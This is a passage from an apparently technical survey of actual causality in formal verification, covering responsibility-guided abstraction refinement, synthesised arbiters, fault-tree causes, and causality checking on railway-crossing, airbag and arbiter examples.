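The preprint contains no experiments, but an approximation of responsibility has had one practical use in hardware verification. Symbolic trajectory evaluation simulates a circuit with three values: 0, 1 and "unknown". An assertion fixes the values of some nodes at certain times and gives the values that other nodes should then have. Every node it does not fix starts as unknown, which keeps the computation small. This is often enough to get a result, since an AND gate with one input at 0 gives 0 even if the other input is unknown. But if one input is 1 and the other is unknown, the gate gives unknown, and if that value reaches the circuit's output, the check has no result.

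The engineer then has to refine the abstraction by replacing some unknowns with symbolic variables that stand for both 0 and 1. Replacing too many can make the computation unmanageably large. Engineers used to choose them by hand, which requires close familiarity with the circuit. Tzoref and Grumberg, in *Automatic Refinement and Vacuity Detection for Symbolic Trajectory Evaluation*, automated the refinement by adding selected constraints to the specification. Chockler, Grumberg and Yadgar (2008) instead estimated each node's degree of responsibility for the output's value and refined the nodes with the highest degrees first. They implemented this in Intel's framework for symbolic trajectory evaluation, and Chockler reports better results than with manual refinement. An approximate degree is good enough here because it only has to put the nodes in a useful order.

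### Synthesised systems that ignore their inputs

Weak specifications are a bigger problem in synthesis, where a tool constructs the system from the specification. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) gives the example of an arbiter for two users. The specification requires that the grants g1 and g2 are never on together, that every request r1 is eventually followed by g1, and that every request r2 is eventually followed by g2. A tool may return an arbiter that satisfies this specification by alternating between g1 and g2 forever, regardless of the requests.

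Coverage can expose this only if one flips the right signals. In the alternating arbiter every grant label is covered, because removing a grant leaves one user without any, and adding one turns both grants on together. But if the states also record the inputs, flipping r1 in any state leaves the specification true, because g1 recurs whether or not r1 is on. In an arbiter that waits for requests, switching r1 on in an idle state would falsify the specification, since the arbiter could stay idle and never give the grant. The vacuity check finds the same problem by replacing r1 with "true". Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that vacuities are common in specifications written in GR(1), a fragment of LTL that synthesis tools often use.

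Kress-Gazit and Torfah also describe skeletons, which are state graphs that mark an output as open wherever the specification allows either value. For an arbiter that does respond to requests, the skeleton shows that serving user 1 first when both users ask at once comes from the tool and not the specification. The engineer can then accept that order or add a requirement. To rule out the alternating arbiter, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest strengthening "r1 implies *eventually* g1" to "r1 if and only if *eventually* g1" at every step. But then a single step without a request from user 1 forbids g1 from then on, so no arbiter can satisfy the formula if user 1 makes a request later. A workable requirement would forbid only grants for which no earlier request is still waiting.

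## Turning a transition system or a fault tree into a causal model

A structural causal model shows how the system would have reacted to a change, which a coverage check does not. Engineers rarely write such models, but they do write transition systems and fault trees, both of which can be translated into structural equations.

### Unrolling a transition system

A deterministic transition system has state variables, inputs, and a function that computes the next state from the current state and inputs. Unrolling it to n steps gives every state variable and input a separate copy for each step. The transition function supplies the equation for each copy of a state variable. The context fixes the initial state and the inputs. Each input also gets an endogenous copy, so that it can be a cause. Every state equation refers only to the step before, so the model has no cycles.

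Take a processor with a fan and an alarm. The fan runs if the load was heavy one step earlier. The alarm comes on if the load was heavy one step earlier and the fan was off at that time. Over three steps, the equations are:

- fan1 = load0, and alarm1 = load0 and not fan0
- fan2 = load1, and alarm2 = load1 and not fan1
- fan3 = load2, and alarm3 = load2 and not fan2

The fan and the alarm are initially off. The load is heavy at steps 0 and 1 but not at step 2. The effect to explain is that the alarm comes on at some step.

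| | fan1 | alarm1 | fan2 | alarm2 | fan3 | alarm3 | Alarm at some step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| load0 ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| load0 ← 0, fan1 ← 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| load1 ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

This example has the same structure as the bottle example. Without the first heavy load, the fan would have been off when the second arrived, and the alarm would have come on a step later. Holding fan1 at its actual value removes this backup, so the heavy load at step 0 is a cause under the modified definition. The heavy load at step 1 is not a cause, because alarm1 does not depend on it.

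### Loops, choices and infinite runs

Unrolling removes cycles that run through time, such as a variable that depends on its own previous value, but not cycles within a single step. If two components read each other's outputs in the same step, with x = not y and y = not x, the equations have two solutions, and an intervention no longer has a definite result.

Nondeterminism causes a different problem. If an arbiter may serve either user when both ask at once, no function gives the next state. The modeller can add an exogenous variable that records the arbiter's choice, and keep that choice in the counterfactual run. But if the intervention removes user 2's request, the recorded choice "serve user 2" may no longer be available, and the modeller has to decide what happens instead. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) names nondeterministic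 models among the most pressing open directions for its method.

A fixed horizon of n steps also changes some questions, since "no grant ever comes" can then only mean "no grant comes within n steps". Unrolling forever isn't a solution, because there may then be no minimal cause. Suppose an input is on at every step, and the effect is that it is on infinitely often. Preventing the effect requires switching the input off at all but finitely many steps. Any set of steps that achieves this still does so with one step removed, so no such set is minimal, and the effect has no cause under the modified definition. This is one reason to describe causes on infinite traces as temporal properties instead of sets of values.

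### States that no run reaches

An intervention can put the system into a state it never reaches by itself. In the fan example, the alarm is never on while the fan is off, because the heavy load that triggers the alarm also starts the fan. The intervention fan1 ← 0 keeps the fan off at step 1 while the alarm is on. The equations still give a result for step 2, where the alarm stays on. This seems a reasonable prediction of what would happen if the fan failed to start.

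However, suppose the designer had written the alarm's rule as "the load was heavy, the fan was off *and the alarm was off*". The extra condition makes no difference in any reachable state, so the two designs have the same traces. But after fan1 ← 0, the second design switches the alarm off at step 2. The running fan at step 1 is therefore a cause of the silence at step 2 in the first design, but only part of a joint cause with the alarm at step 1 in the second. A tool that simplifies circuits may freely add or remove such conditions, so anyone making a causal claim that relies on unreachable states should check that the design's behaviour there is intentional.

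### Searching recorded runs for causes

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, automate the search for causes with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetical constraints have a solution. The input is either a transition system, unrolled without loops, or a set of recorded traces. The solver looks for a cause that meets three conditions:

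- in some run, the cause occurs and the effect follows;
- in some other run, neither occurs;
- in every run that matches the first one on the variables along the causal path, if the cause occurs, so does the effect.

These conditions adapt the Halpern–Pearl definition, but they leave out minimality.

To save time, the method uses two simplified models. It looks for the two runs in a small subset of the traces, since any run it finds there also exists in the full set. It checks the third condition on a coarser model that merges similar states. This model allows more behaviour than the original, so a condition that holds for all its runs also holds for all runs of the original. If either step fails, the method refines the model used in that step and tries again. Any cause it returns meets the three conditions in the full model, but the search may never end. Merging states also makes some interventions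 meaningless, so the method allows only a restricted set of them.

The case studies used recorded traces from three simulators. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to leave a valley, and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Neural networks controlled both. The third simulator was an F-16 fighter jet autopilot with a conventional controller. On Lunar Lander, the method handled 80,000 traces in under 250 seconds. Without abstraction, the solver Z3 reached the 20-minute limit at 20,000 traces, and ordinary data-search routines reached it at 55,000. With abstraction, the data-search routines were also faster than Z3. On 1,000 Mountain Car traces, starting with an initial subset of 1% took 28 refinements and about a second, while starting with 10% took 2 refinements and a tenth of a second.

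In one Mountain Car run, the reported cause of failure was the decision to accelerate right at the first step. Another run started from the same position and speed, accelerated left to gain momentum, and reached the top. The explanation is plausible, but comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the first decision, as an intervention would. A deterministic controller cannot act differently in the same state, so the successful run must come from a different one of the 47 networks, and its later decisions may differ for reasons unrelated to the first. Similarly, in the F-16 example, the method identifies the initial throttle setting as the cause of a climb that exceeded the aircraft's limits, but the successful flight also used a much gentler elevator setting one step later. With the unrolled equations, one could change the first decision and let the same controller continue.

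### Fault trees

A fault tree breaks a system's failure down into the smaller failures that can produce it. The leaves are basic events, such as a power cut. Every other event is the output of a gate. An AND gate fails if all its inputs fail, and an OR gate fails if at least one does. Engineers in fields such as aerospace and nuclear energy use these trees to assess risks before anything goes wrong. Tools can generate the trees from system models.

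Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use the "fish doorbell" in the Dutch city of Utrecht as an example. An underwater camera shows fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public who watch online can ring a virtual doorbell, or the lock's operator can spot the fish on the same camera feed. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails (E), or if both the public (P) and the operator (O) fail to act:

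- alert fails = P and O
- lock fails = E or alert fails

These lines are already structural equations, with one variable for each event. The model needs no unrolling because a standard fault tree has no cycles and no time steps.

The usual analysis computes the minimal cut sets, which are sets of basic events that suffice to make the system fail and have no proper subset that does. Here they are {E} and {P, O}. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) points out that a cut set is sufficient for the failure, but computing it involves no counterfactual test. Cut sets show which events could cause a failure, but after an incident the investigator also wants to know which of the events that occurred actually caused it.

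### Which failures count as causes

Caltais and colleagues work out which events in a fault tree cause the top event (the failure of the whole system) under each version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The gates contain no negation, so only events that occurred can be causes.

- **Original version.** An event is a cause if a path leads from it to the top event and every event on the path occurred. There is one exception, for paths on which an AND gate and an OR gate share an input. Only 10 of 54 real-world fault trees in a benchmark contained such paths.
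- **Updated version.** The path must also pass a further test. The top event still has to occur after one switches off all the other inputs of the OR gates on the path.
- **Modified version.** A set of basic events is a cause if the system would not have failed without them, and no smaller part of the set has this property.

For the fish doorbell, this gives the following causes of the lock's failure:

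| What failed | Original and updated versions | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| E and P | E | E |
| P and O | P; O | P; O |
| E, P and O | E; P; O | E with P; E with O |

In the first row, the public's failure is not a cause because the operator raised the alarm. In the last row, there were two sufficient reasons for the failure, so preventing it would have required working electricity and an alert from at least one side. (The paper's own example for this case gives P with O as the joint cause, but without those two failures the lock would still have failed because of E.)

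If every event in a minimal cut set occurred, each is a cause under the original and updated versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Under the modified version, a joint cause contains at least one event from every minimal cut set that occurred, so causes tend to get larger as more cut sets occur together.

The shape of the tree can also matter. One can rewrite the doorbell's tree as (E or P) and (E or O), which has the same minimal cut sets. If E and P fail and the operator does not, E makes both OR gates fail. A path of failed events now runs from P to the top, and the original version counts P as a cause. The updated version does not, since switching off E would make the second OR gate work again, but it can give different results for other pairs of equivalent trees. For causes made up of basic events, the modified version gives the same result for all equivalent trees.

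Caltais and colleagues call this sensitivity a feature, because a gate stands for a real subsystem that might fail for reasons the tree omits. This defence is fair when the gates match physical parts. When an engineer has only rearranged the formula, the additional cause seems spurious, and the modified version is the safer choice.

None of the versions can recover the order of events from such a tree. The bottle story needs the equation "BH = BT and not SH", which a standard fault tree can't express because it has no "not". If the power failed an hour before anybody missed a fish, the tree still represents the failures as simultaneous.

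### The cost of checking a cause

Checking a cause is hard because it requires finding a contingency and showing that no smaller set would suffice. Under the modified version of the definition, the first task is an NP problem because a proposed contingency is easy to test. The second is a co-NP problem, where a "no" is easy to confirm. Problems that combine one of each form the class D₁ᴾ. Under the earlier versions, even testing a proposed contingency can require a search through many settings, which leads to the harder classes Σ₂ᴾ and D₂ᴾ.

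| Version | Acyclic causal models | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete; NP-complete if all variables are binary | NP-complete |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ-complete; NP-complete for single-variable causes | polynomial time |

Checking a cause in a fault tree is easy under the modified version because freezing other events at their actual values never helps show that a set of events is a cause. To check a set of basic events, one evaluates the tree without them, then once more for each event with that event put back. Finding all the causes can still take exponential time, since it amounts to finding all minimal cut sets of a related tree. Under the original version, the difficulty comes entirely from gates that share inputs. If no gates share inputs, an algorithm by Caltais and colleagues finds every cause in polynomial time.

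### How far solvers get

*Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) turns the check into a single logical formula for a SAT solver, for models with only binary variables. The formula requires the effect to be false, keeps the context, and flips the candidate cause. Every other variable must either follow its equation or keep its actual value, so the solver finds the contingency itself. For the heavy load at step 0 in the fan example, one solution keeps fan1 at 1, as in the table above. The best variant took less than 4 seconds on models with about 4,000 variables, while a brute-force search often failed to finish within 5 minutes on models with just over 30 variables.

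Checking minimality this way means listing every solution of a second formula, which can be slow. Ibrahim and Pretschner avoid this by having the solver flip as few of the candidate's variables as possible. If the candidate is not minimal, the result is a minimal cause within it. They tried this with integer linear programming and with MaxSAT, a form of SAT that satisfies as many optional conditions as it can. Both methods completed all 224 queries on their larger models, of up to 8,207 variables, in under about 100 seconds. The earlier SAT method completed 187, with a limit of two hours per query.

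A third encoding does not need a candidate cause and searches for a cause with the highest degree of responsibility. It solved 63 of 67 queries on the larger models. It took 63 seconds on the artificial model with 8,207 variables, which was mostly a simple tree. On an industrial partner's model of how employees could steal an encryption key, it took about 1,400 seconds with 6,600 variables and ran out of memory with 7,150.

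These methods return one cause at a time. The algorithm by Woydt and colleagues finds all causes under the modified version and is the first with a proof that it misses none. It works backwards from the effect. For each relevant set of earlier variables, it computes which combinations of values are compatible with the effect not happening, then tests every way of dividing the set into a cause and a contingency. The number of stored combinations doubles with each additional binary variable. On a machine with 32 GB of memory, the algorithm completed all 390 test cases, which had up to 15 variables, but ran out of memory at 16.

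Unrolling reaches these limits quickly. The fan example adds three variables per step, so the complete search could cover four or five steps. A circuit with 1,000 state bits would exceed the largest model in the solver experiments after about eight steps.

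## Generating fault trees for a railway crossing and an airbag

Causality checking generates a fault tree from a transition system, whereas Caltais and colleagues look for causes in a fault tree that an engineer already has. Leitner-Fischer and Leue (2012) introduced the method in a technical report, *Causality Checking for Complex System Models*, and the conference version followed in 2013. A model checker usually stops at the first run that violates the specification. In causality checking, it explores all runs, separates those that reach a hazard from those that do not, and reports the smallest combinations of events that lead to the hazard.

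Their running example is a railway crossing with a gate. Each step of a run is one of nine events:

| Train | Car | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ta: approaches | Ca: approaches | Gc: closes |
| Tc: enters the crossing | Cc: enters the crossing | Go: opens |
| Tl: leaves | Cl: leaves | Gf: fails to close |

The hazard is that the car and the train are on the crossing at the same time. Leitner-Fischer and Leue point out that the method behind IBM's red dots would mark the signals "car on crossing" and "train on crossing", a marking that is correct but doesn't explain how both got there.

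### Event order logic

In the run Cc, Gc, Tc, Tl, Go, the train enters while the car is on the crossing. In Gc, Tc, Tl, Go, Cc, the same five events occur, but the car enters only after the train has left. A description of the cause therefore has to include the order of events. Leitner-Fischer (2015), in *Causality Checking of Safety-Critical Software and Systems*, uses event order logic for this purpose. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for order:

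- a *before* b: both events occur, and a comes first;
- a *before* b *without* c: as above, and c does not occur in between;
- *no* c *until* b: b occurs, and c does not occur earlier;
- *no* c *after* a: a occurs, and c does not occur later.

Every such formula has an equivalent in LTL. For example, "a *before* b" becomes *eventually* (a and *eventually* b).

### The conditions for a cause

The conditions follow the structure of the Halpern–Pearl definition, but they compare runs instead of using interventions. Halpern and Pearl can set variables to any values, whereas here the only alternatives are runs that the model allows. Let ψ be a formula that lists the events of a run in their order. It is a cause if it meets four conditions:

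- **AC1.** Some run satisfies ψ and reaches the hazard.
- **AC2(1).** Some run with different events, or a different order, avoids the hazard.
- **AC2(2).** Every run that satisfies ψ reaches the hazard, whatever else happens in it.
- **AC3.** ψ is minimal.

If AC2(2) fails, some additional event must have prevented the hazard, so ψ gains the condition that this event does not occur at that point. A final test, the order condition, removes any ordering that makes no difference.

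Take the run Ta, Ca, Gf, Cc, Tc, which reaches the hazard. The run Ta, Ca, Gc, Tc avoids it, so AC2(1) holds. But AC2(2) fails because of the run Ta, Ca, Gf, Cc, Cl, Tc, which has the same five events in the same order and is safe because the car leaves in time. The formula therefore needs the condition "*without* Cl" between Cc and Tc. Other hazardous runs show that the train and the car can approach in either order. The method finds two causes in total:

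1. The gate fails at some point, a train approaches, and a car approaches and then enters. The train enters before the car has left.
2. A train approaches, and a car approaches and then enters. The gate closes and the train enters before the car has left.

AC2(1), which resembles a but-for test, never excludes anything, because every run that reaches the hazard begins with a shorter run that has not reached it yet, and this shorter run counts as the safe alternative. Leitner-Fischer relies on this in a proof. Only the other conditions can rule out candidate causes, so a "cause" here is a minimal combination of events that is enough to produce the hazard. This is closer to the sufficient reasons of Frenkel and Rutman Moshe than to an actual cause.

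Such a combination can also include ordinary events. "A train approaches" is part of both causes, although trains approach in safe runs too. Leitner-Fischer writes that the method can't separate root causes from events that merely make them possible, and suggests letting the user select the events they suspect.

### Searching all the runs

The algorithm turns these conditions into comparisons between sets of events. One run contains another if it includes all of the other's events. As the model checker finds runs, the algorithm arranges them by length and gives each a colour:

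| Colour | Reaches the hazard? | Contains a red run? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | no | no | Ca, Ta, Gc, Tc, Tl |
| Red | yes | no | Ta, Ca, Gf, Cc, Tc |
| Black | no | yes | Ta, Ca, Gf, Cc, Cl, Tc |
| Orange | yes | yes | Ca, Ta, Gc, Tc, Tl, Go, Ta, Gf, Cc, Tc |

The algorithm takes the causes from the red runs. It compares each red run with the black runs that contain it to find which additional events prevent the hazard, and compares red runs made up of the same events to find which orderings matter. It ignores orange runs because they are not minimal.

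Breadth-first search works best because it finds shorter runs first, so a red run never has to change colour later. Model checkers normally save time by not exploring a state twice, but here that shortcut would miss some of the possible orders of events. Whenever the search reaches a known state by a new path, the algorithm therefore joins this path to the continuations it has already found from that state.

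Leitner-Fischer states a theorem that every run reaching the hazard satisfies at least one reported cause. The colouring, as printed, does not guarantee this, because it ignores order when it tests whether one run contains another. Suppose only two runs reach the hazard: a then b, and b then a then c. The algorithm colours the first run red. The second contains both of the first run's events, so the algorithm colours it orange and discards it. It then reports only "a *before* b", which the second run does not satisfy. Taking order into account when comparing runs would avoid the problem.

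### From formulas to a fault tree

The hazard becomes the top event of the tree, and an OR gate connects it to the causes. Each cause with several events becomes an AND gate or, if order matters, a priority-AND gate, which requires its inputs to occur in sequence. Even this gate can't express every condition in the logic, so the tool attaches the full formula to it. The tree for the crossing is:

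- **Car and train on the crossing together** (OR)
  - **Gate failure** (priority-AND): Gf, Ta, Ca, Cc, no Cl, Tc
    - *Constraint:* Ca before Cc, and Cc before Tc without Cl
  - **Gate closes too late** (priority-AND): Ta, Ca, Cc, no Cl, Gc, Tc
    - *Constraint:* Ca before Cc, and Cc before both Gc and Tc without Cl

Neither branch covers a car that drives through the failed gate into a train already on the crossing, presumably because the model does not allow this. The tree can only be as complete as the model, and an engineer who knows real crossings might notice such a gap.

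All generated trees have this flat shape. An engineer's tree usually breaks a failure down by subsystem, which makes it easier to see where each failure belongs in the design. Leitner-Fischer suggests comparing the two kinds of tree to find wrong assumptions in the engineer's version or in the model. His evaluation covers causes, run times and memory, but not this comparison.

If the model includes failure rates, the method can also assign a probability to each cause. Leitner-Fischer and Leue (2013) report in *On the Synergy of Probabilistic Causality Computation and Causality Checking* that, in this setting, the fault trees were much smaller than the counterexamples they were derived from.

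### The airbag and other systems

The automotive supplier TRW provided the architecture of the airbag system. A microcontroller evaluates the sensor data. A transistor controls the power supply, and an ignition chip fires the airbag after it receives an "arm" and then a "fire" command. The hazard is that the airbag goes off without a crash. The 2012 model had 155,464 states and 20,300 hazardous runs, from which the method found five causes:

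- the ignition chip has a short circuit;
- the transistor's output sticks at "on", and then the ignition chip's output does too;
- the microcontroller fails, then switches on the power and sends both commands;
- the transistor sticks at "on", then the microcontroller fails and sends both commands;
- the microcontroller fails and switches on the power, then the ignition chip sticks at "on".

Only the short circuit sets off the airbag by itself. In the second cause, the order of events matters because the chip can't fire without power. But an output stuck at "on" would presumably still be on when the power arrives later, so an engineer should check whether the order matters in the real hardware.

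On this model, the breadth-first search took 195 seconds and 3.5 GB of memory, compared with about one second and 26 MB for model checking alone. The dissertation improves on this by exploring the model twice. The first pass keeps only the minimal hazardous runs, and the second tests for event order and for events that prevent the hazard. The dissertation also uses a smaller airbag model and adds three systems. The times below are for the two-pass version with ten parallel threads.

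| System | States | Hazardous runs | Causes | Time (s) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway crossing | 133 | 41 | 2 | 0.7 | 18 |
| Airbag | 2,952 | 1,399 | 5 | 1.6 | 19 |
| Embedded control system | 6,013 | 90 | 6 | 0.8 | 18 |
| Train odometer | 11,722 | 1,579 | 3 | 1.4 | 19 |
| Airport radar, one channel | 1,230,516 | 611,376 | 2 | 50 | 196 |
| Airport radar, two channels | 46,389,412 | 15,285,473 | 2 | 1,102 | 6,967 |

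(The numbers of causes come from the reported formulas. The dissertation's summary table gives four for the control system and two for the odometer.)

Exploring the two-channel radar model without looking for causes took 14,669 MB of memory, about twice as much as the causality check, even though the check has to explore the same model. Leitner-Fischer does not explain the difference. The one-pass version ran out of memory on this model on a machine with 144 GB.

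The odometer measures a train's speed and position with a wheel sensor and a radar sensor, and a monitor checks both. The hazard is an undetected sensor failure. The causes are a wheel sensor failure at low speed, the same failure at high speed, and a radar sensor failure. In each case, the monitor must also fail before it has detected anything. This condition would be hard to find by reading counterexamples, because one also has to compare them with safe runs.

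In the worst case, the added work grows with the square of the number of runs, which can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Limiting the length of the runs can reduce this work. With a limit of 15 events, checking the two-channel radar took 52 seconds and found the same causes. Leitner-Fischer defends such limits by noting that ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, mostly requires the analysis of at most two simultaneous failures. But the limit applies to all events, not just failures, and the airbag's third cause needs four events for a single failure. A short search can also miss an event that would have prevented the hazard.

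Beer, Heidinger and colleagues use a SAT solver to search runs up to a fixed length. They report that this is efficient for large models.

The original algorithms are available in the tool SpinCause, which takes models written in Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. Engineers who do not write Promela can use QuantUM, which generates the formal model from UML or SysML design diagrams and displays the resulting fault tree. The tree can show whether redundant components are independent enough for the standard to allow less strict development requirements for each. In the airbag system, the transistor, the ignition chip and the microcontroller do not qualify.

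Few researchers seem to have pursued this approach. In 2026, Caltais and colleagues wrote that earlier work linking actual causality and fault trees was limited to generating fault trees from trace data and translating attack trees, the cybersecurity counterpart of fault trees, into causal models.

### Failures that only an infinite run can show

All these hazards are unsafe states, so a finite run can show that the system has reached one. If the requirement is that the gate eventually opens again, no finite run can show a violation, because the gate might still open later. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) extends the conditions, including the one on order, to lasso-shaped counterexamples, so that the effect can be the violation of any LTL formula.

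The extension still requires a complete list of the system's traces. Listing them is harder than before because a run can go round one loop any number of times before it enters the loop it stays in. The paper identifies finding all the lasso-shaped counterexamples efficiently as the main challenge and leaves the implementation to future work.

### Blaming components for one observed run

Apart from the gap described above, causality checking gives an engineer all the ways to reach a hazard in the model, whereas a single counterexample shows only one. But it does not identify which events caused the hazard in a particular run. Suppose an airbag's log shows that the transistor stuck at "on", then the ignition chip stuck at "on", and later the chip had a short circuit. The log matches two of the five causes, and the method does not determine which one fired the airbag. The formulas also give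 only the relative order of events, not the exact steps at which they matter.

In *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems*, Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu start from one observed run and ask which components are to blame. They assume the analyst has each component's specification but not its implementation. In their example, three components share a battery and may together use at most 31 units of energy per step.

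| Energy used at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 (allowed 6) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Component 2 (allowed 12) | 0 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Component 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 0 | 31 | 33 | 33 |

Component 2 takes too much from step 2 on. Component 3 is supposed to reduce its own use by the excess one step later, so it should have dropped from 7 units to 1 at step 3. It did not, and the total exceeded the limit.

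Dimitrova and colleagues distinguish two tests for a set of components. The set passes the *fault mitigation* test if the requirement would have held had these components behaved correctly, despite the faults of the others. Here components 2 and 3 each pass alone, since the total at step 3 would have been 25 or 27. The set passes the *fault manifestation* test if its observed faults are enough to violate the requirement even when all the other components behave correctly. Only components 2 and 3 together pass this test. Fault mitigation resembles the but-for test, and fault manifestation resembles the search for sufficient combinations in causality checking.

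Answering either question requires assumptions about how the other components would have reacted. Repairing component 2 changes the inputs to component 3, and a specification does not determine what a faulty component would do with them. Earlier definitions each built in one rule for reconstructing these reactions. The framework of Dimitrova and colleagues specifies the set of alternative runs separately, so one can apply several rules to the same run and compare the results. They argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. Assigning legal liability calls for cautious rules that give high confidence in the result, while an engineer who is debugging can accept less certain causes if they are easy to compute and point to relevant components.

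## Why an arbiter granted access: causes as temporal properties

An analyst with a model of the whole system can compute how its components would have reacted to a change instead of assuming it. *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, by Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, does this for infinite runs. Its causes and effects are temporal properties, such as "user 1 eventually makes a request", so one cause can cover infinitely many steps. A cause can also specify exact steps, which is not possible in event order logic.

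The example is a synthesised arbiter that alternates between two users and ignores their requests. Suppose that in an observed run, user 1 asks for the resource and gets it. Did the request cause the grant?

### Two arbiters

The alternating arbiter has two states and gives grants to user 1 at even steps and to user 2 at odd steps.

The responsive arbiter starts idle and answers a request with a grant one step later. If both users ask at once, it serves user 1 and then user 2. During a grant to one user, it reacts only to requests from the other. (Coenen and colleagues number the users 1 and 0.)

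The candidate cause is *eventually* r1, and the effect is *eventually* g1. To test the candidate, we remove all of user 1's requests, keep user 2's unchanged, and recompute the outputs.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, observed | r1, g1 | r2, g2 | r1, g1 | r2, g2 | r1, g1 |
| Alternating, without r1 | g1 | r2, g2 | g1 | r2, g2 | g1 |
| Responsive, observed | r1 | r2, g1 | r1, g2 | r2, g1 | r1, g2 |
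| Responsive, without r1 | – | r2 | g2 | r2 | g2 |

All four traces continue in the same pattern forever. Without the requests, the alternating arbiter still gives user 1 every grant, so the requests did not cause them. The responsive arbiter gives user 1 none, so its grants depended on the requests. This difference can't be seen in the observed traces alone, because both satisfy *always* (r1 implies *eventually* g1), and in both a grant accompanies or directly follows each of user 1's requests.

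### The three conditions

In general, a cause C is a set of input sequences, an effect E is a set of output sequences, and π is the observed trace. C is a cause of E on π if three conditions hold:

- **PC1.** The inputs of π lie in C, and its outputs lie in E.
- **PC2.** For every input sequence outside C that is as close as possible to the inputs of π, there is a contingency under which the effect does not occur.
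- **PC3.** No proper subset of C satisfies PC1 and PC2.

The conditions follow AC1 to AC3 of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. An intervention here only has to change inputs, and it can change them directly because no equation links one input to another (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023, *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*).

AC3 removes unnecessary conjuncts, which makes a cause weaker. PC3 looks similar but favours smaller sets of input sequences, which are stronger properties. Unnecessary conjuncts already fail PC2. In the responsive arbiter, for example, the candidate "r1 at step 0 and r2 at step 1" fails PC2 for the effect "g1 at step 1", because one of the closest ways to make the candidate false is to remove only user 2's request, and the grant at step 1 still comes.

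PC3 excludes candidates that are too weak. The weakest is the property "true", which contains every input sequence. It passes PC2 for any effect because no sequence lies outside it to test. For the alternating arbiter, "true" is the only cause of *eventually* g1, since no input could have prevented the grant and every other candidate fails PC2. This is a reasonable way to report that the inputs didn't matter. Finkbeiner and Siber note that this result departs slightly from Halpern's definition, which requires some change that avoids the effect and would therefore find no cause.

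For the responsive arbiter, Coenen and colleagues give *eventually* r1 as the cause. It satisfies PC1 and PC2, but PC3, applied strictly, selects a narrower property. User 1 made requests only at even steps, so the closest way to make "r1 at some even step" false is to remove exactly those requests, and this property therefore also satisfies PC1 and PC2.

In an infinitely unrolled causal model, the same cause would consist jointly of the requests at step 0, step 2, and so on forever, because user 1 goes without a grant only if all these requests disappear. The temporal property replaces this infinite list with one short formula. Finkbeiner and Siber prove a general correspondence for finite models with binary variables, in which the parts of a joint cause become alternatives joined by "or" and separate causes become conditions joined by "and".

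### Causes that depend on even and odd steps

LTL can't express "r1 at some even step". Coenen and colleagues therefore use QPTL, which extends LTL with quantifiers over propositions. One can then introduce a helper proposition q that is on at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on:

there is a q such that q, and *always* (q if and only if *next* not q), and *eventually* (q and r1).

*Actual Causality in Reactive Systems* (Frenkel, 2023) gives an example where this precision helps with debugging. An idle arbiter gives user 1 priority. After each grant it becomes idle again, ignoring any requests made during the grant. Both users make requests at every step, so user 1 receives a grant at every odd step and user 2 never receives one, which violates the specification *eventually* g2.

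The cause is "r1 at every even step", because removing any one of these requests would have given user 2 access. The more obvious candidate, *always* r1, fails PC2. One of the closest ways to make it false is to remove only the request at step 1, when the arbiter is busy with a grant, and user 2 still doesn't get access.

On this trace, IBM's red dots would mark only the missing grants to user 2, whereas the temporal cause identifies the responsible signal and the steps at which it mattered.

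### Which input sequences are closest

Coenen and colleagues compare two input sequences by their changes from the observed one. One sequence is closer than the other if its changes are a proper subset of the other's. The test of *eventually* r1 therefore keeps user 2's requests, because removing them too would add a change.

A closest sequence may not exist, for the same reason that an infinitely unrolled model may have no minimal cause. Suppose user 1 makes a request at every step and the candidate cause is "infinitely often r1", which is *always eventually* r1 in LTL. In any sequence that violates this property, the requests eventually stop for good, and a sequence where they stop one step later is closer to the original. PC2 then has no closest sequences to check, so the candidate would satisfy it whatever the effect was.

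The remedy is to compare only sequences that make the candidate false in the same way. The negation of "infinitely often r1" is *eventually always* not r1. Two sequences are comparable only if they satisfy the part after each temporal operator in this negation at the same steps. (For *until*, only the right-hand side counts.) The sequence that stops after nine requests satisfies *always* not r1 from step 9 on, and the one that stops after ten satisfies it from step 10 on, so they are no longer comparable. Both count as closest, and PC2 tests both. The comparison still prevents needless changes, so if user 2 also makes requests at every step, a sequence that removes those too is not among the closest.

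This remedy makes the comparison coarse. Finkbeiner and Siber point out that with a single input that is always on, every sequence in which it is on only finitely often now counts as closest, including the one in which it never comes on. The comparison also depends on how the candidate is written, because adding a redundant subformula to the negation can change which sequences are comparable. Finkbeiner and Siber's own definition does not require closest sequences to exist.

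### Why outputs sometimes have to be reset

Suppose user 1 sends the responsive arbiter two requests in a row. The arbiter grants the first at step 1 and ignores the second, which arrives during the grant. The effect is again *eventually* g1, and the candidate cause is r1 at step 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | r1 | r1, g1 | – | – |
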